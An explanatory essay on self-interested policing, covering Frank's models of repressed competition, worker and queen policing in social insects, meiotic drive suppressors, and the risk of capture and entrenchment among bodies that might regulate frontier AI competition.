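# Who polices the policer: self-interest among those who suppress competition, in biology and AI governance

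## What does it mean for a policer to serve itself?

In evolutionary biology, policing is behaviour by which some members of a group stop others from gaining at the group's expense. Honeybee workers eat eggs laid by other workers, and some genes silence others that would otherwise get into more than their usual half of an animal's sperm. Human societies use courts, inspectors and treaties for much the same purpose. A policer is any individual, gene, firm or institution that stops others in this way. Groups often work better with policers, but a policer also has its own interests, which may not match the group's.

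The same problem has come up in AI governance, the field concerned with how societies steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Companies and states are competing to build the most capable systems, and many people in the field fear that competitors will cut corners on safety to avoid falling behind. Any plan to restrain that competition has to put someone in charge of enforcing it.

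### Why groups need policing

When ten herders share a pasture, a herder who adds another animal gets all the milk from it, while all ten share the damage to the grass. Similarly, under natural selection, an individual that takes a larger share than its neighbours leaves more offspring, so this behaviour spreads within the group, even though a group full of such individuals does badly. Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, treats this as the basic tension of social life: neighbours compete with each other, yet each depends on how well the whole group does.

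Frank sees two main ways for most species to limit competition within a group. If the members are close relatives, selection can favour restraint, because the neighbour who benefits carries many of the same genes. Biologists call this kin selection. Otherwise, something has to take away the chance to compete, which Frank calls repression of competition. A member that cannot beat its neighbours can do better only by making the whole group do better, so the group starts to behave like a unit.

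Frank's basic model of this is short. Every individual has a level of competitiveness, z, and a level of policing, a. Its reproductive success, w, is

w = (1 − ca − dz) × [ā + (1 − ā)z/z̄] × [1 − (1 − ā)z̄]

where a bar marks the average for the group. The opening bracket is what the individual has left after paying for its policing (at cost c) and its competing (at cost d). The middle bracket is its share of the group's resources: the members split a fraction ā evenly and fight over the rest. The final bracket is the success of the group, which falls as unpoliced competitiveness rises.

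Suppose competing does not directly reduce an individual's success, so that d is zero. Without policing, competitiveness settles at 1 − r, where r is relatedness, roughly the chance, above the population average, that two individuals share a gene through common descent. Frank counts an individual as part of its own group, so r is 1/10 among ten strangers. Average success is r, so the strangers have a tenth of what they would have had if nobody had competed. Policing can get started whenever r is less than 1 − c, where c measures how much policing reduces the policer's own success. Among the strangers, c must be below 0.9. In a group with r at 0.75, it must be below 0.25, because close relatives already compete less and a policer among them has less to gain.

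Frank then let individuals differ in strength. A given amount of policing uses a smaller fraction of a stronger individual's resources. Even when the differences were small, the weaker members soon stopped policing altogether and left it to the stronger ones. So in this model the policers are the members who were already stronger, and they also have the most to gain from controlling everybody else.

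*Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* (Ågren, Davies and Foster, 2019) surveys real organisms for actions that evolved, at least in part, to reduce selfish behaviour within an alliance, and finds them at every level of biology. Breeding male superb fairy-wrens punished helpers that experimenters had stopped from helping at the nest. Elephants carry extra copies of a gene that makes damaged cells kill themselves, which may explain why cancer kills them less often than it kills humans. The bobtail squid picks up new bacteria every generation to produce light, yet eliminates nearly all those that don't produce it.

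The three biologists concede that a survey like this can count only the cases where somebody has looked for enforcement, so they also built mathematical models of several systems. Enforcement evolved in all of them under a wide range of conditions. In one model, early self-copying molecules sharing a cell had too little common interest to cooperate much, but enough to make policing worthwhile, and the policing then made cooperation possible. A policer therefore needs a stake in the group's survival, but it does not have to be public-spirited.

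Biologists have linked this kind of suppression to the major evolutionary transitions, in which things that had once reproduced separately became parts of a larger whole. Genes joined into genomes, cells into animals and plants, and insects into colonies. The biologist John Maynard Smith argued in 1988 that a new kind of individual can emerge only if something suppresses the disruptive effects of selection among its parts.

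West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) give policing less credit in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*. They say a transition requires that the parts can no longer reproduce alone, and that so little conflict remains among them that the whole can count as an individual. They point out that multicellular bodies and permanent insect colonies arose only where the group grew from a clone or from the offspring of one lifelong pair, so there was hardly any competition to repress. They make an exception for ants, bees and wasps, where policing evolved later and completed the transition. They also doubt that complete repression evolves easily, since each increase in policing tends to bring a smaller benefit than the last.

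This is a serious objection to the claim that policing built most new individuals, but a much weaker one to the claim that policing holds together groups of unrelated members, where kinship can't help. Human societies are among these groups, and West and colleagues judge that they have met neither condition for a transition. Even a good policer would therefore probably bring rival companies or states to something more like a truce than a harmonious union.

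### The policer is also a player

In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) argued that the rules of a game need a guardian even at a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Economists sometimes say that such an equilibrium enforces itself, but that argument covers only legal moves. In what Hurwicz called the "true game", players can also make illegal moves, so a player with no better legal move may still do well by cheating. The guardian can make illegal moves too, which seems to call for a second guardian to watch the first, and so on without end.

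Hurwicz did not think things were so bad in practice. Some barriers need no guard (he mentions car parks with spikes that slash the tyres of anyone leaving by the wrong exit), some officials are honest and strong enough to discipline the others, and elections help. But his framing leaves out that a policer can do very well for itself without making an illegal move.

A policer can serve itself in four main ways. The crudest is to take what it denies to others, like a warden who drives poachers off a lake and then fishes it. Game theorists count this as one form of corrupt policing. Egg-laying insects that destroy their rivals' eggs may be doing the same.

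A policer can also accept benefits from those it polices, such as a bribe, a job offer, political support or a quiet life. The best-known similar problem in government is regulatory capture. In *Protecting the Public Interest*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Bagley (2010) describes capture as an agency catering to narrow private interests at the expense of the public welfare, and warns that it can look a lot like ordinary cooperation. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a stricter definition, under which an industry captures regulation when, by its own intent and action, it repeatedly pushes the rules or their application away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone alleging capture therefore has to say what the public interest was, and show that policy moved away from it and that the industry did enough to have plausibly caused part of the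 move.

That standard is high, and a lot of famous evidence for capture doesn't meet it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the railroads' new regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, because it could be made useful to the railroads. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but as Carpenter and Moss observe, it shows only that one interested party predicted it. Under their definition, the intent that matters is the industry's, so officials may be captured in good faith after hearing only one side for years.

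A policer may also serve itself by enlarging its own role. Agency self-interest means a regulator's pursuit of its own budget, authority, autonomy or reputation. One possible symptom is mission creep, the spread of its work beyond the original task. This needs no outside inducement, so an agency that the industry loathes may be as self-interested as one it controls. Agency self-interest is also hard to measure. According to Caughey et al. (2009), scholars of public administration have not agreed on what an agency's autonomy is. Some equate it with discretion over policy, others with the reputation and connections that let an agency change what politicians want.

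Finally, a policer can block its challengers. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, define entrenchment broadly as making political change harder than it otherwise would or should be. A policer entrenches itself when it uses its position to make itself harder to challenge or remove. Their main point is that entrenchment does not require rigged elections or unrepealable laws. In 2011, for example, Wisconsin's Republican legislature passed what was formally a labour law that sharply restricted public-sector unions, a mainstay of Democratic campaigns, but exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor.

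Entrenchment can be useful. Constitutions entrench rights on purpose, and a safety rule may do little good if the next government can easily repeal it. But entrenching a rule doesn't require entrenching whoever enforces it, and a self-interested policer has a strong incentive to present the two as inseparable.

### Motive and effect

A selfish policer does not necessarily make the group worse off. In Frank's models, policing spreads only if enough of the benefit goes to the policer or its relatives, so all of it is selfish in the evolutionary sense, yet many groups still gain from it. Policing may also change who reproduces without making the group any more productive.

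Carpenter and Moss draw a similar distinction for regulators. Under strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping the regulation or replacing both it and the agency. Under weak capture, special interests have reduced the regulation's benefits, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. They note that a regulation could be motivated entirely by the industry's interests and still count as weak capture, because the distinction depends on how well the public is served. Motives also can't simply be inferred from results, the method the economist George Stigler recommended, because every regulation redistributes money and so always has winners.

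Suppose a group would lose 100 to unrestrained competition, and a policer prevents 80 of that loss but keeps 30 for itself. The group is 50 better off than with no policer and 30 worse off than with an honest one. Both comparisons are fair, and people arguing about regulation often talk past each other because each side is using a different one. Entrenchment deserves more worry than the other three, probably because a policer that keeps 30 loses a reason not to try for 70 once the group can no longer replace it.

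### Who might police AI competition

The competitors are mainly the companies that train the most capable AI models (frontier developers) and the governments that back them. Proposals to restrain them involve four kinds of policer. A public agency would suppress the training or release of models that fail its safety requirements. A treaty body would suppress states' attempts to get ahead by breaking agreed limits. A leading company would suppress dangerous uses of its own models and, if everyone adopted its standards, corner-cutting by its rivals. Whoever controls compute (the chips and data centres that AI runs on) would suppress large training projects by anyone it had not approved.

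All four would be powerful, and two of them might be competitors themselves, since a leading company is one by definition and the government that controls the chips may be backing one. That resembles Frank's result about the strong taking over the policing, but it would be a mistake to rely on the resemblance. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies multilevel selection theory to firms and AI governance, but cautions that the extension needs care because a firm's routines may evolve somewhat as genes do, but they operate inside structures that people designed, and organisations copy from one another as well as from their predecessors. A legislature can also rewrite a regulator's mandate, which has no equivalent in a honeybee hive.

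The biology is useful for the questions it suggests about an AI regulator, though it proves nothing about how one would behave. What burden does policing impose, and who bears it? Does the job fall to whoever was already strongest? How much of what the policer takes away does it keep? Could the others still get rid of the policer?

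## Do policing queens and workers serve the colony or themselves?

Bees, wasps and ants are good for studying a policer's motives because biologists can film individual policers, dissect them to see whether they lay eggs themselves, and use genetic tests to find out whose sons survive. In a typical colony, a queen lays most of the eggs, while her daughters, the workers, gather food and raise the young. The workers of most species cannot mate but still have functioning ovaries.

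*Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) explains that in these insects, fertilised eggs become females and unfertilised eggs become males. A worker that has never mated can therefore have sons, which compete with the queen's sons for the colony's food and care. Other workers often eat her eggs or attack her while she is laying. Biologists call this worker policing, or queen policing when the queen does it.

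### The arithmetic of sons and nephews

A male has no father, so he carries one copy of each gene. A female carries two, one from each parent. A worker passes any particular gene copy to a given son with probability one half, so her relatedness to her own son is 0.5. The chance that she got that copy from the queen is also one half, and if she did, the chance that the queen passed the same copy to a given son is one half, so the worker's relatedness to the queen's son, her brother, is 0.25.

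Her relatedness to another worker's son depends on n, the number of males the queen mated with (assume that each fathered an equal share of the workers). If the gene came from her father, another worker has the same father with probability 1/n, and then certainly carries the gene, because he had only one copy to give. If it came from the queen, the other worker carries it with probability one half. Together these give a relatedness between workers of 1/4 + 1/(2n). A worker passes half her genes to each son, so the average relatedness of a worker to other workers' sons is half as much:

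1/8 + 1/(4n)

| Queen's mates (n) | Own son | Queen's son | Other workers' sons | What relatedness alone predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | Workers leave each other's eggs alone |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | No preference |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | Workers destroy each other's eggs |

A queen's relatedness is 0.5 to her sons and 0.25 to her grandsons, however many mates she had, so natural selection favours queen policing whenever it does her little harm. If she mated only once, her interests conflict with those of her daughters, whose genes do better when the colony raises nephews instead of brothers.

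Every worker is most closely related to her own sons, however many mates the queen has had. She could therefore gain by eating everyone else's eggs and laying her own.

Biologists have three main explanations for worker policing. Under the relatedness explanation, workers destroy nephews to make room for brothers, which natural selection favours only if the queen had more than two mates. Under the efficiency explanation, worker reproduction wastes labour and food, so policing raises the whole colony's output, and selection can favour it however many mates the queen had. Under the selfish explanation, workers destroy their rivals' eggs to make room for their own.

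### Does relatedness predict policing?

Honeybee queens mate with about ten males, so workers would be expected to police each other. In 1989, Ratnieks and Visscher moved worker-laid eggs from queenless colonies into colonies with a queen, where workers killed them far more readily than they killed the queen's male eggs. The bees made no such distinction among larvae. Foster and Ratnieks (2001), in *The Effect of Sex-Allocation Biasing on the Evolution of Worker Policing*, treat this as evidence that workers cannot tell whose offspring a larva is. Eggs are easier to identify, at least in the common wasp. Oi, Brown and colleagues (2020) write in *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* that the wasp queen marks her eggs with chemicals that workers recognise.

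The honeybee result was consistent with both the relatedness prediction and the efficiency explanation. A better test was to compare species whose queens had different numbers of mates.

Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, gathered genetic data on the parentage of males in 50 species (16 ants, 20 bees and 14 wasps). If relatedness determined who produced the males, workers should have mothered them wherever workers were more closely related to each other's sons than to the queen's, and hardly any elsewhere. After correcting for shared ancestry among the species, Hammond and Keller found no significant link, and the trend ran slightly opposite to the prediction. In 30 of the 43 species where relatedness favoured workers' sons, workers mothered fewer than 10% of the males. They concluded that the harm worker reproduction does to the colony was probably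 the main reason species differed in the workers' share of males. They had a better than 75% chance of detecting a large effect of relatedness, but could easily have missed a small one.

Wenseleers and Ratnieks answered in 2006 with a larger comparison of 90 species, which they summarise in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*. Workers mothered an average of 0.14% of adult males in species where they were more closely related to the queen's sons than to each other's, and 14% where the reverse was true. Among the 48 species with suitable data, worker policing was also more common where relatedness favoured it. Both results held after correcting for shared ancestry.

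A hundredfold difference probably settles that relatedness has some effect. But if relatedness were the only factor, workers in those species should let each other lay, and they still produce only 14% of the males, so something else must be limiting worker reproduction.

Olejarz, Allen and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of worker policing*, also object to how biologists have interpreted the evidence. Researchers had found worker policing in every species they studied whose queens mate several times, and in about 20% of those whose queens mate once. They counted policing in the first group as support for the relatedness explanation, but attributed it to some other benefit in the second. This makes it difficult for a species with singly mated queens to count against the theory.

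A comparison within one species avoids some of these problems, because the colonies differ in fewer other ways. In the saxon wasp, some queens mate once and others several times. Foster and Ratnieks reported in 2000 that workers policed more under queens with several mates, but the study included only nine colonies. Bonckaert and colleagues looked again in 2011 and found no such pattern.

In 2020, *Sociogenetic Organization of the Red Honey Ant (Melophorus bagoti)* described an apparent exception on the other side, a colony whose queen had the genetic equivalent of three and a half mates but whose workers had mothered 12 of its 18 males. The evidence is thin, because only two of the field colonies had produced any males. The ant's nests have many small rooms, so workers may have laid their eggs where no policer was likely to find them.

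### What policing does for the colony

A worker that lays eggs usually does less other work. *Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies* (Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues, 2004) cites measurements from three wasp species in which queenless colonies with laying workers were 50%, 74% and 75% as productive as colonies of the same size with a queen. Some of that shortfall may come from losing the queen, so the figures probably overstate how much worker laying reduces productivity.

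How many workers would lay if nobody policed them? Suppose that e workers lay eggs and w do the work. A worker that switches to laying wins roughly a 1/e share of the colony's males for her own sons, but the colony loses 1/w of its labour and raises fewer young queens and males. Few layers means a large share for each, so more workers switch until the gain no longer exceeds the loss. Ratnieks and Wenseleers give a general formula for this balance, which in a large colony simplifies to

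proportion of workers laying = (1 − R)/(1 + R)

where R is the relatedness between workers. With one mate R is 0.75 and 14% of workers should lay. With two mates the figure is 33%, and with ten it is 54%.

Honeybees come fairly close to this when nobody polices them. If a colony loses its queen and cannot replace her, policing stops, about 40% of the workers lay eggs, and the colony raises a last batch of males before it dies out. When a queen is present, only 0.01% to 0.1% of workers lay. The workers' relatedness is only 0.3, which is too low for kinship to explain such restraint.

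In 2006, Wenseleers and Ratnieks made a wider comparison of the honeybee and nine wasp species. The more reliably a species' policers killed workers' eggs, the fewer workers tried to lay. Without a queen, workers laid less in species where they were more closely related to each other, as expected from kin selection. With a queen, this relationship reversed. They called the result "enforced altruism", meaning that workers give up reproducing because policing has left them little to gain from it.

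Ten species is a small sample, and a doomed colony differs from a healthy one in more than its policing, since workers with no future brood to raise have less reason to refrain from laying eggs. Still, the two comparisons together make a good case that policing changes what workers do, whatever the policers gain from it.

Biologists have studied ants that reproduce by cloning for evidence that policing exists because it helps the colony. If all the workers are genetically identical, each is as closely related to other workers' offspring as to her own, so neither relatedness nor selfishness should explain policing. Hartmann, Wantia and colleagues (2003), in *Worker policing without genetic conflicts in a clonal ant*, studied *Platythyrea punctata*, whose workers can produce daughters without mating. Workers kept the number of egg-layers low by attacking nestmates that began to lay alongside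 the existing ones. By changing how much brood each colony had, the team also showed that this policing can make the group more efficient.

In a later study, *Policing and dominance behaviour in the parthenogenetic ant Platythyrea punctata*, Brunner, Kellner and Heinze (2009) removed the established egg-layer from colonies of the same ant and found that the workers that had policed most actively were the ones whose ovaries then became active. The policers may have been suppressing rivals so that they could lay eggs themselves. Brunner and colleagues suggest that this could still serve the colony, if winning fights is a sign of fertility and the most fertile ant takes over. Colonies are also less clonal than biologists had thought, because separate colonies sometimes merge, and policing is more common in the mixed colonies.

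*Enforcement of Reproductive Synchrony via Policing in a Clonal Ant* (Teseo, Kronauer and colleagues, 2013) describes a clearer case. Colonies of *Cerapachys biroi* have no queen, and relatedness within them averages 0.99. The ants alternate between about 18 days of laying eggs and 16 days of foraging for the larvae. Larvae normally shut down the adults' ovaries, but a few ants' ovaries stay active. Other workers drag these ants out of the nest, pin them down by the legs and often kill them over hours or days.

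Of 201 victims that Teseo and colleagues dissected, 92.5% belonged to the more fertile type of worker, while 93% of 198 attackers belonged to the less fertile type. About 85% of the attacks happened during the foraging phase, when no ants should be laying. In eight colonies the attackers and their victims were identical at every genetic marker tested, and in two more the slight differences did not separate attackers from victims. An attacker therefore seems to gain nothing except a better-run colony. Teseo and colleagues compare the behaviour to an immune system killing cancer cells. They did not count how many offspring colonies raise with and without policing. Instead, they inferred the benefit because the cycle persists even though ants that ignored it could lay more often.

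### Policers with eggs of their own

In other species the policers look much more like competitors. Experimenters split several colonies of the ant *Temnothorax unifasciatus* into halves with and without a queen. In the queenless halves, workers fought to establish a ranking, and several top-ranked workers began to lay eggs. When the experimenters reunited the halves, the queen and most workers did not attack the new egg-layers. A few workers did, mildly and infrequently, and most of these attackers became fertile when the experimenters later removed the queen.

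The experimenters also stained eggs to tell them apart and offered them to the halves with queens. The ants did not single out the workers' eggs for removal. This species seems to have no collective policing, only high-ranking workers suppressing rivals for a position that might fall vacant.

Policing is common in the tree wasp *Dolichovespula sylvestris*, and some of it is done by egg-layers. Wenseleers, Tofilski and Ratnieks (2005), in *Queen and worker policing in the tree wasp Dolichovespula sylvestris*, filmed eight colonies for 16 hours each. Workers laid about half of the male eggs. By the final check, 16 hours into each trial, 91% of the workers' eggs were gone, compared with 4% of the queen's. Averaged across colonies, the queen did 49% of the egg-killing, and her hundred or so workers did the rest.

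Tree wasp queens mostly mate once, so the workers were killing nephews and sparing brothers, who are less closely related to them. Workers also attacked other workers during 54 of 299 attempts to lay. In five of these attacks, the attacker had just laid an egg herself, and all five occurred in the two colonies where workers laid the most. Few cells in the comb are empty, so a worker that kills an egg can free a cell for her own. The three biologists proposed the name "corrupt worker policing", and these wasps may be a natural case of the corrupt punishers that game theorists model. But five attacks are few, and the team usually could not tell whether an attacker also laid eggs. It also did not measure how policing affected colony output.

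Better evidence comes from the bumblebee *Bombus terrestris*, whose queen also mates once. Zanette, Miller and colleagues (2012), in *Reproductive Conflict in Bumblebees and the Evolution of Worker Policing*, watched ten colonies late in the season, when workers had started to lay. Workers laid 69% of the eggs, but only about 7% of their eggs escaped being eaten. Queens ate 49% of the eggs destroyed, workers seen laying ate 28%, and other workers ate 23%.

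Many of those other workers were probably not neutral either. When Zanette and colleagues dissected workers they had seen eating eggs, 17 of 22 had active ovaries, compared with 36 of 96 workers they had not seen eating any. The selfish explanation does not easily account for the five egg-eaters with inactive ovaries, although they may have been preparing to lay later.

Workers' eggs hatched about as often as the queen's (58% against 61%), so the bees were not just removing dead eggs. An earlier experiment had found that worker reproduction did little or no harm to bumblebee colonies, which weakens the efficiency explanation.

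In both species, workers hardly ever ate the queen's eggs, which is hard to explain by self-interest. A worker making room for her own sons should destroy brothers (relatedness 0.25) in preference to nephews (0.375). Wenseleers and colleagues suggest that tree wasps spare the queen's eggs because many contain sisters. That explanation fits bumblebees less well late in the season, when nearly all of the queen's eggs are male. The bees may be unable to tell an egg's sex and follow a fixed rule of sparing anything that carries the queen's scent. If so, the queen's own policing and her scent marks together let her outcompete workers who lay more than twice as many eggs as she does.

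### What would separate the explanations

The explanations differ in which individuals should police and what should happen if policing stopped. If relatedness drives policing, workers should police more when their queen has mated with more males, and workers that never lay eggs should take part. If efficiency drives it, colonies should raise fewer offspring when experimenters block policing. If the policers are serving themselves, workers that eat eggs should be more likely to be fertile than other workers, and their own eggs should tend to replace the ones they destroy.

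An experiment that blocked policing in colonies with a queen, counted the offspring and traced their mothers would be more useful than another comparison between species. Olejarz and colleagues note that reliable data on how policing affects colony output are hard to find.

Their own contribution is a mathematical model of how much those data matter. It follows a gene that makes workers police. While the gene is rare, a colony that has it gets it either from a queen with one copy, in which case half of her daughters police, or from one of her n mates, in which case 1/n of them do. Whether the gene spreads depends on the colony's output and the proportion of males that are the queen's sons at those two levels of policing.

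When a queen mates with two males, a gene for worker policing spreads if colonies where half the workers police produce even slightly more offspring than colonies with no policing. When she mates with one male, relatedness predicts no policing, but Olejarz and colleagues give an example in which the gene spreads because output rises by 0.1% when half the workers police and by 0.31% when all of them do. When she mates with three, relatedness predicts policing, but in another example losses of 0.1% and 0.21% at those same levels of policing are enough to stop the gene from spreading.

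Those thresholds are tiny partly because of an assumption that policing works almost as well with half the workers as with all of them. In the single-mate example, the queen produces 99% of the males when half the workers police, and 100% when all of them do. If policing by half the workers secured her only 75%, the same formula would require a gain of nearly 7% from full policing (assuming that output rises in step with the number of policers). The relatedness prediction is therefore more fragile where a few policers are enough than where nearly all the workers are needed.

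In the model, policing can also persist under conditions where it could not have started. Under some conditions a rare gene for policing dies out, but if every worker already polices, a gene for not policing cannot spread. Policing in a living species may therefore be left over from conditions that have since changed. The model does not cover the selfish explanation, because its policers destroy other workers' eggs but gain no extra sons of their own.

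Policing may also save the colony food. Foster and Ratnieks point out that workers under a singly mated queen are three times as closely related to their sisters as to their brothers, and that some ants kill male larvae to raise more females. Workers' eggs are all male, so eating them removes males before the colony has spent food on them. In their main model, this saving makes policing advantageous however many mates the queen has had, if the colony loses more than 23% of its investment in each larva it kills.

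Policing may also depend on the colony's stage of growth. *A real-time feedback system stabilises the regulation of worker reproduction* (2023) notes that in a Japanese *Diacamma* ant, queens and workers suppress egg-laying by workers while the colony is growing, but relax this suppression once it has about 100 workers. The queen mates only once, so relatedness does not change as the colony grows. The pattern fits the idea that policing protects the colony's growth.

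Some egg-eating may not be policing. Biologists had long listed the Florida carpenter ant, *Camponotus floridanus*, among the species whose workers police under a singly mated queen. But in 2024, *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* pointed out that its workers are very reluctant to lay even without a queen. Workers took about 60 days to produce their first eggs, and between 32% and 58% of queenless groups laid none within 160 days. If workers never lay while the queen is there, they have no worker eggs to police, and they may just destroy any egg that smells unfamiliar.

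### Getting past the police

Insect policers do not have complete control. In the tree wasp, the danger to a worker's egg falls quickly as the egg ages. Policers removed 58% of eggs in the first two hours, 16% in the next two and 4% in the two after that. In the ant *Temnothorax crassispinus*, colonies spread over several nests for part of the year, which leaves some workers without a queen. Giehr, Senninger and colleagues (2020) found in *Ant workers produce males in queenless parts of multi-nest colonies* that when the parts of a colony reunited, the ants readily accepted the larvae these workers had produced.

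Other workers cheat more actively. Ratnieks and Wenseleers describe Cape honeybees whose eggs escape policing, possibly because they smell like a queen's, and Asian honeybees that enter unrelated queenless colonies to lay eggs where policing has stopped. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill the queen. She is their mother and the colony's main egg-layer, but she also polices them, eating about half of the eggs they lose.

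## Why do genes suppress cheating genes, and whose interest does that serve?

An animal's genes depend on one another much as the workers in an insect colony do. They normally reach the next generation only through the animal's eggs or sperm, so most of them do better when the animal has more offspring. But an animal usually carries two versions of each gene, one from each parent, and each egg or sperm gets only one of them, so one version can also gain by keeping the other out of the eggs or sperm.

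Normally each of a gene's two versions gets into half of the eggs or sperm, a rule biologists call Mendel's first law. A version that gets into more than half is called a driver, and the process is called meiotic drive.

### How a driver works and how another gene stops it

The fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* has a driver named Dox on its X chromosome. A male's X-bearing sperm produce daughters, and his Y-bearing sperm produce sons. As sperm mature, small proteins replace the larger ones that the DNA was wound around, which lets the DNA pack tightly. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) explains that Dox probably makes a protein of this kind, and that it somehow disrupts the development of Y-bearing sperm. More than 80% of the male's offspring are then daughters, who all inherit his X.

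Wild males rarely show this effect, because most have a suppressor, Nmy (short for "not much yang"), on another chromosome. Tao, Araripe and colleagues (2007) found in *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. II* that Nmy began as a copy of Dox. Part of the copy's sequence appears twice, in opposite directions, so the RNA made from it folds back on itself. The cell cuts the folded RNA into short pieces that match Dox's RNA and uses them to silence Dox. Males in which neither gene works also have equal numbers of sons and daughters, so Nmy is needed for an equal sex ratio only when Dox is active.

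### The parliament of genes

In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh argued that suppressors like this should be common. A driver that harms its carrier also harms most of the carrier's other genes, which gain nothing from the drive. These genes share an interest in stopping it, and they far outnumber the driver, so a suppressing mutation is likely to arise in one of them. Leigh called them a "parliament of genes", and showed mathematically that natural selection could favour a suppressor of a sex-ratio driver.

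Genes can't vote, however, so each suppressor has to spread on its own merits. Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, worked out when it would. Their driver gains by changing some trait of its carrier, such as the sex ratio of its offspring. A carrier with one copy passes the driver to a fraction (1 + t)/2 of its offspring, but has a fraction h fewer offspring in total. The driver spreads if

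(1 + t)(1 − h) > 1

A driver that is passed to 90% of offspring has a t of 0.8, so it can spread even if it reduces its carrier's number of offspring by up to 44%.

If nothing stops it, the driver spreads until every animal has two copies. There is then no other version left for it to displace, but it still does harm. If a suppressor appears on another chromosome and reduces its carrier's offspring by a fraction c, the carrier loses c instead of h, so the suppressor spreads whenever c is less than h.

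This is also why more harmful drivers are usually suppressed sooner. Suppose the suppressor reduces offspring by 1% (c = 1%). If the driver reduces offspring by 10%, animals with the suppressor have 10% more offspring than the rest. If the driver reduces them by 40%, animals with the suppressor have 65% more. The suppressor reduces offspring by the same proportion in both cases, because it usually silences the driver before the driver makes any protein. A driver that reduces offspring by less than 1% escapes suppression but does little damage.

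Mild drivers tend to become stronger, because a stronger version replaces a weaker one as long as its extra transmission outweighs its extra harm. This can push h above c. Scott and West conclude that drivers tend to evolve towards their own suppression.

They then let new drivers and suppressors keep appearing. Leigh's word for the genes that would gain from a particular distortion was a "cabal", and Scott and West write θ for the fraction of the genome that belongs to it. Drivers arise in the cabal and suppressors in the rest of the genome. Over a long period, the average distortion of the trait is about

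k × θ/(1 − θ) × (rate of new drivers ÷ rate of new suppressors)

where k is the distortion that an unsuppressed driver causes, and both rates are per gene. The size of the genome drops out, because a larger one produces more of both. In women, the genes that would gain from a surplus of daughters make up about 4% of the genome. If the two rates are equal, the average distortion is about 4% of k. But if suppressors arise a tenth as easily as drivers, it is 42% of k, so a large majority can still do badly when suppression is hard to invent.

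Evidence from flies fits the model reasonably well. Scott and West cite studies in which wild populations with stronger sex-ratio drivers also had stronger suppression, and in which laboratory populations evolved suppressors after researchers introduced a driver.

The model treats an individual's interest as whatever benefits most of its genes. This is reasonable for most animals, because most of their genes share the animal's fate and have an even chance of getting into each egg or sperm, so they gain only if the animal has more offspring. Genes that can move are different. Some bacterial genes sit on plasmids, small pieces of DNA that can move between cells, so they can spread even if they make their current host help its neighbours more than is good for the host. In the fungus *Podospora*, two drivers sit inside a large piece of mobile DNA, which lets them move to a new place in the genome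 and drive again.

### Suppressors with a stake in the outcome

Linked genes lie close together on a chromosome and are usually passed on together. A gene linked to a driver, or to the version it competes with, does not have an even chance of being passed on. *Mendel's First Law* (Veller 2022) compares suppressors among these few linked genes with suppressors in the rest of the genome.

Suppose an animal has one copy of a driver that gets into 90% of its offspring. Without drive it would have 100 offspring, but drive reduces its fertility and it has only 80. Whether a gene elsewhere in the animal would gain from suppression depends on where it sits:

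| Position of the gene | Share of offspring, with drive → without | Copies passed on, with drive → without |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly linked to the driver | 90% → 50% | 72 → 50 |
| Same place on the rival chromosome | 10% → 50% | 8 → 50 |
| On a different chromosome | 50% → 50% | 40 → 50 |

A suppressor on a different chromosome pair from the cheating gene, or driver, gains only because the animal becomes more fertile, so its interest matches the animal's. A suppressor on the rival chromosome, the driver's partner in the pair, would gain even if drive did no harm to fertility. Genes close to the driver lose from suppression, and selection can favour those that strengthen the drive. Segregation Distorter, a driver in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, has at least three such helpers. Chromosomes that carry it also often have inversions, flipped stretches of DNA that keep the driver and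 its helpers together.

Veller's model follows suppressors over many generations and gives a different answer from the table, where the rival chromosome looks like the most likely source. The driver in the model harms offspring that inherit two copies of it. With drive, 90% of the offspring that get a gene from a different chromosome also get the driver, but with suppression only 50% do. A suppressor on a different chromosome therefore ends up in healthier descendants, and its advantage grows with the strength of the drive. A new suppressor next to the driver's own copy stops the drive but is still inherited along with the harmful driver, so it almost always dies out.

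Veller calculates that, for a driver that reaches 90% of offspring, a suppressor on a different chromosome is about 1.6 times as likely to survive and spread as one that appears right beside the driver's position, on either chromosome of the pair. The ratio falls to about 0.8 if the driver works in only one sex, as most do. Since most genes are on other chromosomes, the suppressor should usually come from one of those. In the simplest version of the calculation, where chromosomes are equally long and never swap segments, a species needs only three different chromosomes for this to hold even when drive works in one sex.

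When drive is weak, suppression is more likely to come from partisans, the suppressors on the driver's rival chromosome. If a driver reaches 52.5% of offspring, a species needs more than 11 chromosomes for suppression to come usually from genes on other chromosomes. Suppose that offspring with two copies of this driver are 10% less fit. By Veller's formulas, a partisan has an advantage of about 2.5%, compared with 0.125% for a suppressor on a different chromosome. If suppression itself reduces fitness by 1%, only the partisan can spread. So when drive is weak or suppression greatly reduces fitness, the suppressor tends to be a gene that improves its own transmission by stopping the driver.

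A partisan suppressor may also protect only itself. In fission yeast, the driver wtf13 makes a poison that reaches all the spores and an antidote that stays in the spores that inherit wtf13. *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry* (Bravo Núñez, Lange and Zanders, 2018) describes a related gene that makes only an antidote. This suppressor weakens the driver's advantage but rescues only the spores that inherit it, so spores with neither gene still die. It resembles a policer that keeps part of what it takes from the cheat.

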